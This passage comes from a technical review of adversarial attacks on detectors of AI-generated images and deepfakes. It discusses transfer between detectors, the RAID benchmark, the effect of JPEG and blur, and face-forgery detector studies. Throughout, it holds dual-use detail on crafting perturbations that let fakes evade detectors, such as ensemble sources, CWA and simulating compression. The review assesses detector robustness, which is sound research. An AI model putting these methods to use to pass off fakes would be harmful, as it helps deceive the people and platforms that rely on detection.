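Platforms don't disclose exactly how they process images, so Mavali and colleagues approximated the processing with JPEG compression, blur and noise. This weakened the white-box attacks, but even extreme settings only brought detector accuracy back to about 50%. When the attacks were crafted against Grag, the average accuracy of the other detectors rose slightly with processing and levelled off below 60%.

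Perturbations from DRCT-ConvB, which had transferred worst, seemed to transfer much better after processing. But the processing also made the detectors less accurate on unattacked images, so it must account for some of the apparent improvement.

The revised version of the study tests five attacks at 8/255 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, GPT-4o and Chameleon, a collection of especially realistic fakes. The next table gives the AUROC of UnivFD on the Stable Diffusion images, without the defence being tested. Its AUROC was 0.959 before any attack or processing.

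| Attack | No processing | Medium processing | Heavy processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.620 | 0.796 | 0.683 |
| Ensemble | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.663 |
| Diverse inputs | 0.000 | 0.068 | 0.575 |
| Universal | 0.185 | 0.785 | 0.678 |
| Query-based | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.686 |

The attack with diverse inputs also reduced UnivFD's AUROC to 0.000 on both Chameleon and GPT-4o images, and the ensemble attack reduced it to 0.001 on Chameleon and 0.000 on GPT-4o. A white-box PGD attack had the same effect, so the source models for these two attacks probably included UnivFD or a close relative such as DRCT-CLIP, which uses the same encoder. These figures are therefore a poor guide to transfer between unrelated detectors. The 0.620 for PGD is above the white-box result of zero, so it must reflect transfer at least in part.

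On the Stable Diffusion images, medium processing undid about half or more of the damage from PGD, the ensemble attack and the universal attack, but barely changed the small effect of the query-based attack. The diverse-input attack did great damage and kept nearly all its effect, with an AUROC of 0.068 on Stable Diffusion images, 0.033 on Chameleon and 0.099 on GPT-4o.

Heavy processing is harder to interpret without a row for unattacked images, but the query-based attack can serve as a baseline because it did little harm before processing. Under heavy processing, its AUROC of 0.686 is almost the same as PGD's 0.683 and the universal attack's 0.678, so most of the remaining loss for these three attacks comes from the processing. The diverse-input attack still lowers AUROC by about 0.11 more than the query-based attack does.

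In a case study, Mavali and colleagues also found commercial detection vulnerable to attacks computed without access to it.

### PGD images from UnivFD, tested on RINE

Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a comparison with the missing control in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*. Using images from the CycleGAN part of a standard test collection, they computed perturbations on UnivFD with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on RINE, which uses features from intermediate layers of the same CLIP encoder.

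Their own attack, DuFIA, targets the middle of the network instead of its output. It estimates how strongly each internal feature hᵢ affects the loss, using dimmed copies of the image and a copy with randomly altered frequencies. Features that still matter in these altered copies are more likely to matter to other detectors too. If λᵢ is the average of the two estimates, the attack takes momentum steps to maximise

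L = Σ λᵢhᵢ

The table shows RINE's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. The blur has a standard deviation of 0.64 pixels, and the noise columns give the strength of the noise in colour levels.

| Images | None | JPEG 90 | JPEG 60 | JPEG 30 | Blur | Noise 8 | Noise 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 99.3% | 98.7% | 90.0% | 88.5% | 99.3% | 90.3% | 65.1% |
| PGD | 48.5% | 73.6% | 74.9% | 80.3% | 60.6% | 66.7% | 62.5% |
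| Momentum | 29.9% | 40.5% | 56.3% | 65.7% | 38.3% | 44.6% | 61.1% |
| DuFIA | 23.5% | 30.1% | 44.5% | 55.1% | 29.3% | 32.8% | 59.1% |

Subtracting an attack's row from the unattacked row gives the damage due to that attack. For PGD, this is 50.8 percentage points without processing, 25.1 at JPEG quality 90, 15.1 at 60 and 8.2 at 30. Light compression halves the effect of PGD and barely reduces the detector's performance on clean images. At quality 30, compression alone lowers RINE's score by 10.8 points, which is more than the further drop caused by the attack.

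Under the strongest noise, the noise itself caused nearly all of the 36.8-point loss, and PGD accounts for only 2.6 points. Reading the attacked row alone could therefore give the false impression that the perturbation had survived.

DuFIA survives compression much better than PGD. It accounts for 68.6 points of the damage at quality 90 and 33.4 at quality 30. The momentum attack accounts for 22.8 points at quality 30. It distorts images slightly less than PGD does, so larger changes can't explain its advantage.

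The CycleGAN results may overstate DuFIA's advantage, however. Over all the test sets, without processing, RINE's accuracy was 37.7% under DuFIA and 38.6% under the momentum attack, a gap of 0.9 points compared with 6.4 on CycleGAN. The shared encoder also makes transfer easier, so the study doesn't establish how well PGD perturbations would work after processing against a detector with a different backbone.

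### Processing can defeat a detector by itself

*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) targets a more varied set of detectors. GramNet is a ResNet-18 that analyzes texture, D³ and RINE use CLIP, and SPAI is a transformer that models the frequencies of real photographs. The paper measures each detector's recall, the share of fakes it catches at a threshold of 0.5.

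JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced GramNet's recall from 93.54% to 0.48% without any attack. Even an attack that had no effect on GramNet would therefore look almost perfect after this compression.

One of the attacks, MIG, is an iterative method that uses momentum and replaces the ordinary gradient with an average of gradients along a path to the image. With a budget of 16/255, it reduced average recall from 90.36% to 45.8% on detectors it had not used as a source, a drop of about 45 points. After JPEG compression, average recall was 55.07% on unattacked fakes and 46.37% on attacked ones, so the attack accounted for a drop of only about 9 points, or about 11 if GramNet is left out as a target.

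The average hides large differences between pairs. Perturbations survived well between the two CLIP-based detectors, as the recall figures below show.

| Processing | D³, no attack | D³, MIG from RINE | RINE, no attack | RINE, MIG from D³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG 75 | 63.18% | 10.87% | 72.87% | 35.23% |
| Strong blur | 74.12% | 27.57% | 78.87% | 44.27% |
| Half size | 77.16% | 12.25% | 81.84% | 19.14% |
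| Double size | 85.31% | 1.43% | 93.95% | 7.23% |

Doubling the image size protected both detectors least, probably because both shrink the image again before classifying it. Blur protected them most. Its standard deviation of 2 pixels was about three times that of the strongest blur used by Zhu and colleagues, so it is also more noticeable to a viewer.

A perturbation that transfers badly can even help the target detector. After JPEG compression, RINE caught 72.87% of unattacked fakes but 84.84% of fakes that MIG had perturbed using GramNet. Awad and colleagues conclude that processing magnifies differences between source-target pairs, whereas Mavali and colleagues found that it made good sources worse and poor sources better. They may disagree because they used different measures. Heavy processing tends to push all images towards one label, which moves recall towards 0% or 100% but brings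 accuracy on a mixture of real and fake images closer to the middle.

High recall after processing doesn't necessarily mean that a detector works well. Blur alone raised GramNet's recall to 98.67%, perhaps because the detector labeled most blurred images as fake, including genuine ones.

File formats can distort results even for unattacked control images. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector whose AUROC appeared to rise by 0.022 under JPEG compression, but the real photographs in its test set were already JPEGs. When the researchers first re-encoded all the images at the same quality, the rise halved to 0.011. A detector trained on such a mixture might also learn to associate compression with real photographs, and compressing a fake would then help it pass as real.

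### Computing the attack through the processing

An attacker who expects compression can include it in the attack. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, used PGD with the loss averaged over simulated resizing, compression and screenshots. They confined the perturbation to a band across the top or bottom of the picture, where a meme might have its caption. The band took up 22% of the picture's height, and the budget within it was 16/255.

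In the main results, a bottom-band attack on a CLIP-based detector lowers AUROC from 0.996 to 0.705, and 78% of fakes pass as real. The results with confidence intervals, supposedly for the same test, show an AUROC of 0.938 and 35.6% of fakes passing. These figures are close to those for a universal perturbation (0.923 and 34.5%), so the authors may have mixed up the two attacks. The main results also list an accuracy of 88.5%, which is impossible if half the images are fake and 78% of the fakes pass.

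Either version indicates that a local perturbation can survive processing that the attacker planned for. But Budhkar and colleagues don't compare it with a perturbation computed on unprocessed pixels, so it is unclear how much the planning helped.

### What attacks on uncompressed pixels show

An attack on unrounded pixels measures how close an image lies to the detector's decision boundary, but it doesn't establish that a saved file would fool the detector. A test on a saved PNG is more realistic, and its result applies directly when the detector receives that same file, for example when a platform scans uploads before compressing them or an investigator has the original. The results at 1/255 indicate a practical risk in these cases.

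Anyone checking a picture saved from social media has only the processed copy. Results on uncompressed pixels can overstate how well an attack works on that copy, as they do for PGD attacks transferred between UnivFD and RINE. They can also understate how often fakes pass, because compression alone may make the detector miss them. When plain PGD fails after compression, an attacker can still try adding momentum, diverse inputs or simulated processing.

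These studies all simulated the processing rather than posting attacked images to a live platform. They also didn't estimate how many of the images people already share are perturbed.

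## RAID: one perturbation computed against seven detectors

Researchers in most transfer studies choose their own source detectors for computing perturbations, so a developer can't easily compare a new detector with earlier ones. RAID, a benchmark that Eddoubi and colleagues first posted in June 2025 and have since revised, supplies ready-made attacked images. The team computed each perturbation against seven detectors at once to make it likely to fool others too. A developer only has to run a detector on the original and attacked images and compare its AUROC on the two sets.

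### Source images and detectors

The benchmark starts from 4,800 photographs in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images. Four text-to-image generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL, and DeepFloyd IF) each produced one image from every caption. With the original photographs, this makes 24,000 images, a fifth of them real. Attacking every image at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 gives 72,000 attacked images. The current version repeats this with three attack algorithms, giving 216,000 attacked images in three splits, the main one using PGD.

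Each generated image has the same file format and compression strength as its paired photograph, so a detector cannot treat JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph. Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this shortcut in *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World*. They trained their detector, LaDeDa, on JPEG photographs and PNG fakes and tested it on StyleGAN images. When they compressed only the fakes, at a JPEG quality of 90, its accuracy fell from 100% to 52.9%.

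Unsurprisingly, several published detectors did badly on RAID's source images before any attack. Attacking a detector that already fails would show little, so Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of the seven on 11.5 million images from D³, a dataset built in the same way and unrelated to the detector called D³. The table gives the AUROC on 1,000 unattacked images from the first version of the study.

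| Detector | Network | AUROC as published | AUROC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Corvi | ResNet-50 without early downsampling | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| LaDeDa | ResNet-50 limited to small patches | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt | 0.94 | Not retrained |
| UnivFD | CLIP, final layer | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| RINE | CLIP, intermediate layers | 0.88 | Not retrained |
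| DRCT-CLIP | CLIP | 0.73 | Not retrained |

RAID left three detectors unchanged, partly so that the seven would not all share a training set. The choice of which to retrain seems somewhat arbitrary, since Corvi's published version already had a higher AUROC than RINE or DRCT-CLIP.

The attack perturbs both real and generated images, and attack success rate (ASR) here means the relative fall in AUROC. A forger who alters only fakes would usually achieve a lower ASR.

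All images are 256 by 256 pixels, but four of the seven detectors (the three CLIP-based ones and DRCT-ConvNeXt) use only the central 224 by 224. Only the other three detectors' gradients therefore determine the perturbation in the outer 23% of each image.

### A step larger than the budget

Eddoubi and colleagues varied the step size and the number of iterations at all three budgets before settling on ten steps. The clearest result came from a step of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, the size they had used in the first version. At 8/255, this step gave an ASR of 40.1%, compared with 64.8% for the setting they selected.

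A step of 0.05 is 12.75 colour levels, but the budget is only 8. The attack starts from the original image, so the first step takes every colour value past the limit, and the projection puts it back at +8 or −8. The result is the FGSM image. If the gradient for a value at +8 then changes sign, the next step takes that value to −4.75, on the other side of its original colour, and the step after that takes it to −8 or back to +8. Apart from values near the ends of the colour range, every colour value stays at least 4.75 levels from its original after the first step. The attack can't reduce a change that is slightly too large without reversing its direction.

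Such reversals also interfere with one another, as in the three-value detector, and thousands of values in a real image may reverse in the same step. The same step size fits within a budget of 16/255 and is only 40% of a budget of 32/255.

The projection keeps every image within the budget, so the mistake is not visible in the output. A tester who used this step would conclude that the detectors are more robust than they are.

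The first version may contain an example. It described DRCT-ConvNeXt as inherently robust because the detector still caught some fakes under a white-box attack at 16/255. In the revised tests, a white-box attack at half that budget reduced its AUROC to 0.01. The two versions also calculate AUROC differently, so the step size may not fully explain the change. The first version's white-box AUROCs are all close to 0.5, the value that results when a detector gives every image the same label and AUROC is calculated from the labels instead of the scores.

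With the revised settings, PGD's average ASR on detectors left out of the attack was only 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points lower at each budget than that of APGD, which adjusts its own step size. A better step size would therefore probably gain little. The starting point also made little difference, as the standard deviation of the ASR over three random starts was at most 1.4 points for any detector.

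### Random noise and visible damage

To test whether large perturbations lower a detector's AUROC just by spoiling the image, Eddoubi and colleagues added Gaussian noise with the same maximum change as the attack. The noise gave an ASR of 9.8% to 15.9%, compared with 64.8% to 86.8% for the selected attacks across the three budgets. Most of the damage must therefore come from the direction of the perturbation.

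The control is weaker than it looks because noise with the same maximum change as the attack can have less total distortion. Scaling the noise until its largest value reached the budget would make the typical change only about a fifth of the budget, since a Gaussian sample of almost 200,000 values contains a few very large ones. PGD moves many more values close to the limit. Noise with the same root-mean-square change as PGD would be a stricter test. It would probably do more damage than 15.9%, but it is unlikely to come near the attack because random changes tend to cancel out.

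The distortion is considerable in any case. The next table lists the average ASR on left-out detectors alongside the SSIM and LPIPS values given earlier. Lower SSIM and higher LPIPS mean more distortion.

| Budget | Average ASR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70.6% | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 81.7% | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 88.7% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Going from 8/255 to 32/255 adds 18 points of ASR and makes LPIPS more than four times as large.

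Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, left RAID out of their tests because they judged its images to be visibly degraded. They measured the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the features of generated images with those of real ones, and is lower when the two sets are more alike. The KID was 0.026 for RAID and 0.008 for images from the dataset they used instead. But they give no KID for RAID's unattacked images, so part of the gap may come from its older generators. They also don't say which perturbation budget they measured, and RAID's images are much cleaner at 8/255 than at 32/255. Because they left out RAID, their results, which cover attacks on an image's content, don't establish how their own detector would fare against PGD.

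### Perturbations from a single detector

With full access to each detector, PGD achieved an ASR of at least 93.7% on all seven at a perturbation budget of 16/255, and at least 96.1% at 8/255. A larger budget can't make a detector safer, because every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. The slightly lower minimum at 16/255 must come from the ten-step search or the choice of test images.

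Perturbations transferred from one detector to another either very well or hardly at all. The table shows the ASR at 8/255 for five of the seven detectors. The last row uses a perturbation computed against all six detectors other than the target.

| Source | Corvi | DRCT-ConvNeXt | LaDeDa | DRCT-CLIP | UnivFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi | 100.0% | 86.7% | 55.1% | −2.2% | 4.9% |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt | 6.3% | 99.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 2.9% |
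| LaDeDa | 4.9% | 1.7% | 100.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| DRCT-CLIP | 2.9% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 100.0% | 90.5% |
| UnivFD | 3.2% | 6.3% | 24.3% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| Other six together | 73.4% | 61.0% | 48.3% | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The negative figure means that the perturbation slightly raised the AUROC.

Attacks transferred among the three CLIP-based detectors, including RINE, with an ASR between 73.3% and 96.2%, and between the Wang and Corvi detectors with an ASR above 90% in both directions. Attacks computed on the three CLIP-based detectors lowered the AUROC of the Wang and Corvi ResNets by less than 5%, about the same as at 16/255. The two families use different frequencies, as described earlier, which probably explains much of the gap.

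In the table, a shared encoder also mattered far more than shared training images. UnivFD, Wang and Corvi were all retrained on D³, yet perturbations computed against Wang and Corvi, which are both ResNets, reduced UnivFD's AUROC by at most 4.9%. Those computed against DRCT-CLIP, which had a different training set, reduced it by 90.5%. According to the code that Eddoubi and colleagues released, DRCT-CLIP and UnivFD use the same size of CLIP encoder, with the same 14-pixel patches.

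However, perturbations did not always transfer well between CNNs. Those computed against Corvi worked well on DRCT-ConvNeXt, but those computed against DRCT-ConvNeXt had little effect on Corvi. Whether the two detectors appear to have similar weaknesses therefore depends on which direction is tested.

### Six sources against the seventh

For the main test, Eddoubi and colleagues left out each detector in turn, computed perturbations against the other six, and tested them on the one left out. The last column gives results for the Common Weakness Attack (CWA), which is designed to find weaknesses shared by several source models.

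| Detector left out | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, 32/255 | CWA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 53.8% | 73.5% | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| Corvi | 73.4% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt | 61.0% | 78.2% | 83.0% | 82.4% |
| LaDeDa | 48.3% | 54.7% | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| UnivFD | 75.3% | 86.5% | 88.9% | 90.6% |
| RINE | 89.1% | 94.3% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| DRCT-CLIP | 93.6% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 96.5% |

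At 16/255, the attack success rate ranged from 54.7% to 97.6%. The first version of the study described ensemble attacks as comparable to white-box ones, which is fair for DRCT-CLIP and RINE but not for LaDeDa.

More surprisingly, for each of the seven targets at 8/255, some single source did better than all six sources together. Corvi alone reached 99.1% on Wang, for example, while the ensemble that included Corvi reached only 53.8%.

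This happens because each colour value can move in only one direction. The attack averages the gradients of the six source detectors and then takes the sign, so where they disagree, the largest gradients determine the direction. When Wang is the target, Corvi is the only source that closely resembles it, and the same perturbation also has to fool three CLIP-based detectors. The cross-entropy loss may add to the problem, since it gives the most weight to detectors that the image already fools.

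The ensemble is much more reliable than a single source when the attacker doesn't know the target and so can't choose the best source for it. Corvi, the best single source overall, had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 46.1% on the other six detectors, while the ensemble averaged 70.6%. The ensemble's lowest ASR on any target was 48.3%, whereas each of the single sources fell below 5% on at least one target.

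CWA seems to reduce the conflict between sources. It raised the ASR on Wang from 53.8% to 93.7% at 8/255, and its average of 85.7% at that budget was higher than PGD's at 16/255. *TransferBench* (2025), which compared 13 ensemble attacks on other tasks and models, had found that averaging the losses did as well as more elaborate methods. For deepfake detectors this was true only at the largest budget, where the two attacks had nearly equal averages and CWA did worse than PGD on UnivFD (70.9% compared with 88.9%).

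### Why the patch-based detector resisted most

LaDeDa had the lowest ASR of the seven at every budget. Eddoubi and colleagues give no reason, but its design suggests one.

In an ordinary ResNet, each output depends on a large part of the picture. Cavia and colleagues replaced most of the filters that are three pixels wide with filters one pixel wide, so each output depends on a patch of only 9 by 9 pixels. The network gives every patch a fake score, and the average of these scores is the logit for the whole image:

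z = (1/N) · Σ φ(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is patch i, φ is the network and N is the number of patches, 729 for a typical input.

A perturbation has to shift most of the patch scores in the same direction to change z by much. One computed on LaDeDa itself does this, and the white-box ASR was 100%. If a perturbation from another detector shifted each patch's score by 1, up or down at random, the shifts would mostly cancel and the average would typically move by 1/√729, or about 0.04. Real perturbations are not random in this way, but averaging weakens the effect of any that lack a consistent local effect.

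Broad patterns are also hard to detect in such small patches. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels changes only gradually across a nine-pixel patch, so the patch contains little more than a slight change in brightness. The results for perturbations computed against a single detector fit this explanation. At 8/255, perturbations from the two ordinary ResNets, which contain finer detail, lowered LaDeDa's AUROC by 48.8% and 55.1%, while those from the CLIP-based detectors lowered it by 22.5% to 27.8%.

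LaDeDa was also by far the worst source, with an average ASR of 6.2% on the other six detectors. They apparently rely little on the features it uses. These results don't prove that the patches are the cause. Testing that would require two versions of the detector that differ only in patch size.

LaDeDa's resistance also depends partly on how it is measured. Its AUROC started at only about 0.80, and the ensemble reduced it to 0.41 at 8/255. Wang's AUROC had a larger relative fall, from 0.98 to 0.45, but was still slightly higher than LaDeDa's. At 16/255 LaDeDa kept the highest AUROC of the seven, but at about 0.36 it was well below chance.

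Direct attacks confirm that LaDeDa's design protects it only against perturbations made for other detectors. In *Nearly Solved?*, Levy and Liebmann (2024) expected LaDeDa to be especially fragile because it relies on such small details. Their white-box PGD attack on it produced a perturbation with a visible grid of 9-by-9-pixel squares. They also attacked it with a gradient-free genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful perturbed images, combines them and adds random changes. With a budget of 10/255, the genetic algorithm flipped about 70% of the fakes that LaDeDa had caught, compared with about 30% for a CLIP-based detector.

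Both detectors in this comparison are weak. On unattacked images from the same test set, the LaDeDa used here had an AUROC of 0.80 and the CLIP-based detector had an AUROC of 0.64. The comparison does not contradict RAID, where the attacker gets no feedback from LaDeDa.

### Detectors outside the pool

Leaving out one detector to test the attack favors the attacker, because most of the seven detectors are very similar to at least one of the other six. When UnivFD is left out, for example, the attack can still use two other CLIP-based detectors. A detector built on a different network would have no similar detector in the pool.

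Eddoubi and colleagues therefore tested the images perturbed against all seven detectors on nine other detectors. Four were baselines that they had trained on D³, each with a single linear layer on top of a fixed network. Two of these used versions of DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without captions. One used a very small transformer, and the last used CoDE, a transformer trained to tell real images from generated ones. The ASR was only 12.6% to 27.7% on the baselines, but it ranged from 20.0% to 81.1% on the five independent detectors.

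The 81.1% fall is clearly mostly a transfer effect, but the smallest falls are hard to interpret. Gaussian noise alone had caused falls of up to 15.9% on the detectors in the pool, and it was not tested on the nine outside the pool. A fall of 12.6% could therefore be mostly a reaction to noise, or mostly a transfer effect on a detector that tolerates noise well.

The four baselines were trained on the same data as four of the seven source detectors, but they probably resisted the attack better than most of the independent detectors did. This is further evidence that sharing training data does little to help perturbations transfer unless the networks are also similar. In a small test on 50 fakes, the combined accuracy of two commercial services fell from 63% to 22%, so the perturbations can also work on systems whose design is not public.

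### Why failing means more than passing

RAID's perturbations are fixed, and each is only one of the many that its budget allows. If A is a detector's AUROC on the attacked images, and A_min is the lowest AUROC that any permitted perturbations of the same images could produce, then

A_min ≤ A

If A is low, A_min must therefore be low too. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector could have made the RAID images, and one who knew more could do at least as well. So Eddoubi and colleagues say that a model which fails on RAID "will almost certainly be vulnerable to more realistic threat models".

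A detector with a high A can still have a very low A_min. Wang's detector had an AUROC of 0.95 on images with perturbations computed on UnivFD at 8/255, but 0.01 when they were computed on Corvi with the same budget. A detector may do well on RAID only because it differs from all seven source detectors, and a better-chosen source could still defeat it. It may also do well on the PGD split and badly on the CWA split.

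Preprocessing can also help a detector pass the benchmark. The attacked images are saved as PNGs, and the attack doesn't account for later changes to them. When Eddoubi and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again, the ASR on DRCT-CLIP at 16/255 fell from 97.6% to 4.4%. A developer could add this step to a detector and score very well on the benchmark, but an attacker who knew about it could account for it by averaging the loss over shrunken copies, as Hussain and colleagues did for video.

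JPEG compression at quality 75 was less effective. It lowered the ASR on the three CLIP-based detectors to between 45.2% and 67.2%, but hardly changed it on most of the CNN-based ones. These figures compare the compressed, attacked images with uncompressed originals, so they include any harm compression does by itself.

Eddoubi and colleagues recommend reporting results on the unattacked images as well as those at 16/255 and 32/255. Without the unattacked results, a detector that can't recognise images from these generators would appear to have been fooled by the attack. The 8/255 results are worth adding, because failure at 32/255 may not predict failure under perturbations that a viewer would overlook.

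The benchmark will also become easier to pass even if detectors don't become more robust. Its images are public, so developers can train on them, and a detector could learn to recognise these perturbations without resisting new ones. The newest of its four generators dates from 2023. Eddoubi and colleagues plan to add newer generators, but they would also have to update the source detectors to keep the attack close to what a current attacker could do.

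## Transfer between face-manipulation detectors: two studies from 2026

The detectors in RAID differ in network, pretraining and training data, so its results can't fully separate these possible causes of transfer. Two studies from 2026 measured transfer between detectors of manipulated faces and got very different averages. In January, Serrano and colleagues reported that PGD perturbations fooled detectors other than the one they were computed on 89.8% of the time. In September, Mamede and colleagues found average success rates of 7.21% for one attack and 19.52% for another, with almost the same budget. The detectors in the January study are much more alike than you would expect from their names, which probably explains a large part of the gap.

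### Five detectors and four test conditions

Serrano and colleagues took their test conditions from DUMB, a framework that Alecci, Conti and colleagues introduced in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023). The name refers to dataset source, model architecture and class balance, three ways in which an attacker's setup can differ from the defender's. In about 13,000 tests of 14 attacks, these mismatches noticeably reduced the attacks' success. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to models trained to resist attacks. Serrano and colleagues kept the class balance fixed and varied the dataset source and model architecture, which gives four conditions.

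Five detectors were trained on FaceForensics++. Xception is a plain convolutional network. UCF is designed to separate the traces common to many forgery methods from those specific to one. RECCE learns to reconstruct genuine faces and uses the reconstruction errors to locate likely forgeries. SPSL also uses the phase spectrum, which records the positions of the waves that make up an image, and SRM adds filters that extract fine noise. The test images came from FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF-v2, which uses a face-swapping method absent from the training data.

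The budget was 9/255, and PGD took four steps of 4/255 from a random start. About one colour value in nine might start too far from the opposite edge of its budget to reach it in four steps. This barely weakened the attack, as the first row of results shows. Each figure is an average over the five detectors.

| Target and test images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector, FaceForensics++ | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
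| Different detector, FaceForensics++ | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Same detector, Celeb-DF | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Different detector, Celeb-DF | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

On FaceForensics++, PGD's success rate fell by only about 10 percentage points against a different detector. Even FGSM, which takes only one step, kept almost four-fifths of its white-box success rate.

### How FPBA works, and why it did worse than PGD

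Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024) introduced the frequency-based post-train Bayesian attack (FPBA) in *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, and designed it mainly for detectors of wholly generated images. Like PGD, FPBA takes repeated sign steps within a perturbation budget, but it computes the gradient on altered copies of the image and on several variants of the source detector.

To alter the image, the attack adds slight noise ξ and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the image as a sum of waves. It then multiplies the strength of each wave by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and transforms the result back:

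Γ(x) = DCT⁻¹( M ⊙ DCT(x + ξ) )

Here M holds the random factors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Diao and colleagues found that different detectors are sensitive to different frequencies, so the altered copies are meant to imitate a range of detectors.

To vary the detector, the attack leaves the source network unchanged and attaches small extra networks gₖ to its internal features f(x). If h is the source's own final layer, variant k has the output

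zₖ = h(f(x)) + gₖ(f(x))

The attack is called Bayesian because it samples several small networks that fit the training data instead of choosing the single best one. This takes much less computation than training several complete detectors. Serrano and colleagues used three small networks and five altered copies of the image, so each step combines 18 gradients, six per network (five from the altered copies and one from the image itself).

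In Diao and colleagues' own tests, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, FPBA transferred better than PGD, with an average success rate of 50.5% compared with 42.1% over two datasets and two source detectors. FPBA was meant partly to improve transfer from convolutional networks to vision transformers, but on the standard vision transformer its success rate was 2.4 to 10.5 points higher than PGD's, and it still succeeded on less than 17% of images when the source was MobileNet.

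Serrano and colleagues found the opposite order, with FPBA 30 points behind PGD on different detectors. Their version of FPBA was probably too weak, since it succeeded on only 85.8% of images even with full access, compared with 99.6% for Diao and colleagues' version. They wrote it from the published pseudocode, ran four steps instead of ten, and fitted the small networks by standard gradient descent instead of the original sampling method, which may have left the three networks with little of the intended variety. FPBA may also have had little advantage because imitating unfamiliar detectors doesn't help much if the target closely resembles the source. Both explanations are inferences, but if either is right, PGD's lead here is weak evidence about attacks on dissimilar detectors.

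### What the Celeb-DF figures measure

Serrano and colleagues conclude from the Celeb-DF results that attackers don't need access to the defender's data, because the success rate stays around 50% or higher. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it includes no attacker whose source detector was trained on different data than the target. All the detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from Celeb-DF.

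The success rate in this study also includes mistakes that the detectors would have made without the attack. Serrano and colleagues don't report how many there were, but the AUROCs on unattacked images, 0.954 for FaceForensics++ and 0.798 for Celeb-DF, allow an estimate. If the scores of real and fake images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at its best threshold would misclassify about 12% of images on FaceForensics++ and about 28% on Celeb-DF.

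If all of those images stay misclassified after the attack, PGD's success rate on different detectors would be about 88% on FaceForensics++ among images that the target first labelled correctly, slightly below the reported 89.8%. The same correction would lower PGD's rate on Celeb-DF from 66.7% to about 54%, and FGSM's from 49.2% to about 30%. The true rates on Celeb-DF may be lower still, because a threshold that suits FaceForensics++ is unlikely to be the best one for another dataset.

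The result for the "same detector, Celeb-DF" condition is hard to explain. According to the paper's formulas, the source and target are the same network, so this is a white-box attack on unfamiliar images, and PGD should succeed almost every time. It succeeded on 65.1% of them, slightly less than when the source was a different detector. Serrano and colleagues don't discuss this. The two datasets may have been processed differently, but without an explanation, the Celeb-DF figures are weak evidence about transfer in either direction.

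### Five detectors with the same backbone

Serrano and colleagues chose the five detectors to represent the diversity of current methods, and they describe an attack from one to another as an attack across architectures. Their training setup follows *DeepfakeBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 15 detectors with shared code and data processing. DeepfakeBench lists Xception as the backbone, the main feature-extracting network, of four of the five detectors (Xception, UCF, SPSL and SRM).

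It lists the fifth, RECCE, under "designed networks", but Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022) built RECCE on Xception too, in *End-to-End Reconstruction-Classification Learning for Face Forgery Detection*. All five detectors therefore have an Xception core and differ in the parts around it and in the training objective.

These additions seem to change the detectors' behaviour little. Yan and colleagues tested the detectors on six versions and subsets of FaceForensics++, where plain Xception had an average AUROC of 0.945 and the other four ranged from 0.936 to 0.953. They suggest that some of the improvements reported for elaborate detectors may come from pretraining or data augmentation.

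The five also shared their training images and probably their starting weights. DeepfakeBench starts from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, wherever it can. Serrano and colleagues write that they trained their models "from scratch", which could mean random starting weights or just that they didn't start from a finished detector. The 89.8% is therefore best read as a rate for closely related models that share a backbone and training data.

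### Matched comparisons among 60 detectors

Mamede and colleagues set out to measure how much each kind of similarity matters. They trained one detector for every combination of three properties:

- **Backbone:** three CNNs (EfficientNet-B4, ResNet-34 and Xception) and three transformers (Swin-T, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S).
- **Pretraining:** on ImageNet or on face recognition.
- **Training fakes:** face swaps, reenactments, edited faces, wholly synthetic faces, or all four.

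The researchers tested 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Using each detector as the source for attacks on the other 59 gives 3,540 ordered source-target pairs. For every source, the researchers perturbed the same 2,000 fakes with a budget of 8/255, once with AutoAttack and once with CW-EOT, the Carlini–Wagner attack averaged over random transformations. With full access, both attacks succeeded more than 99.7% of the time on average, so weak transfer can't be because the attacks generally failed on their own sources.

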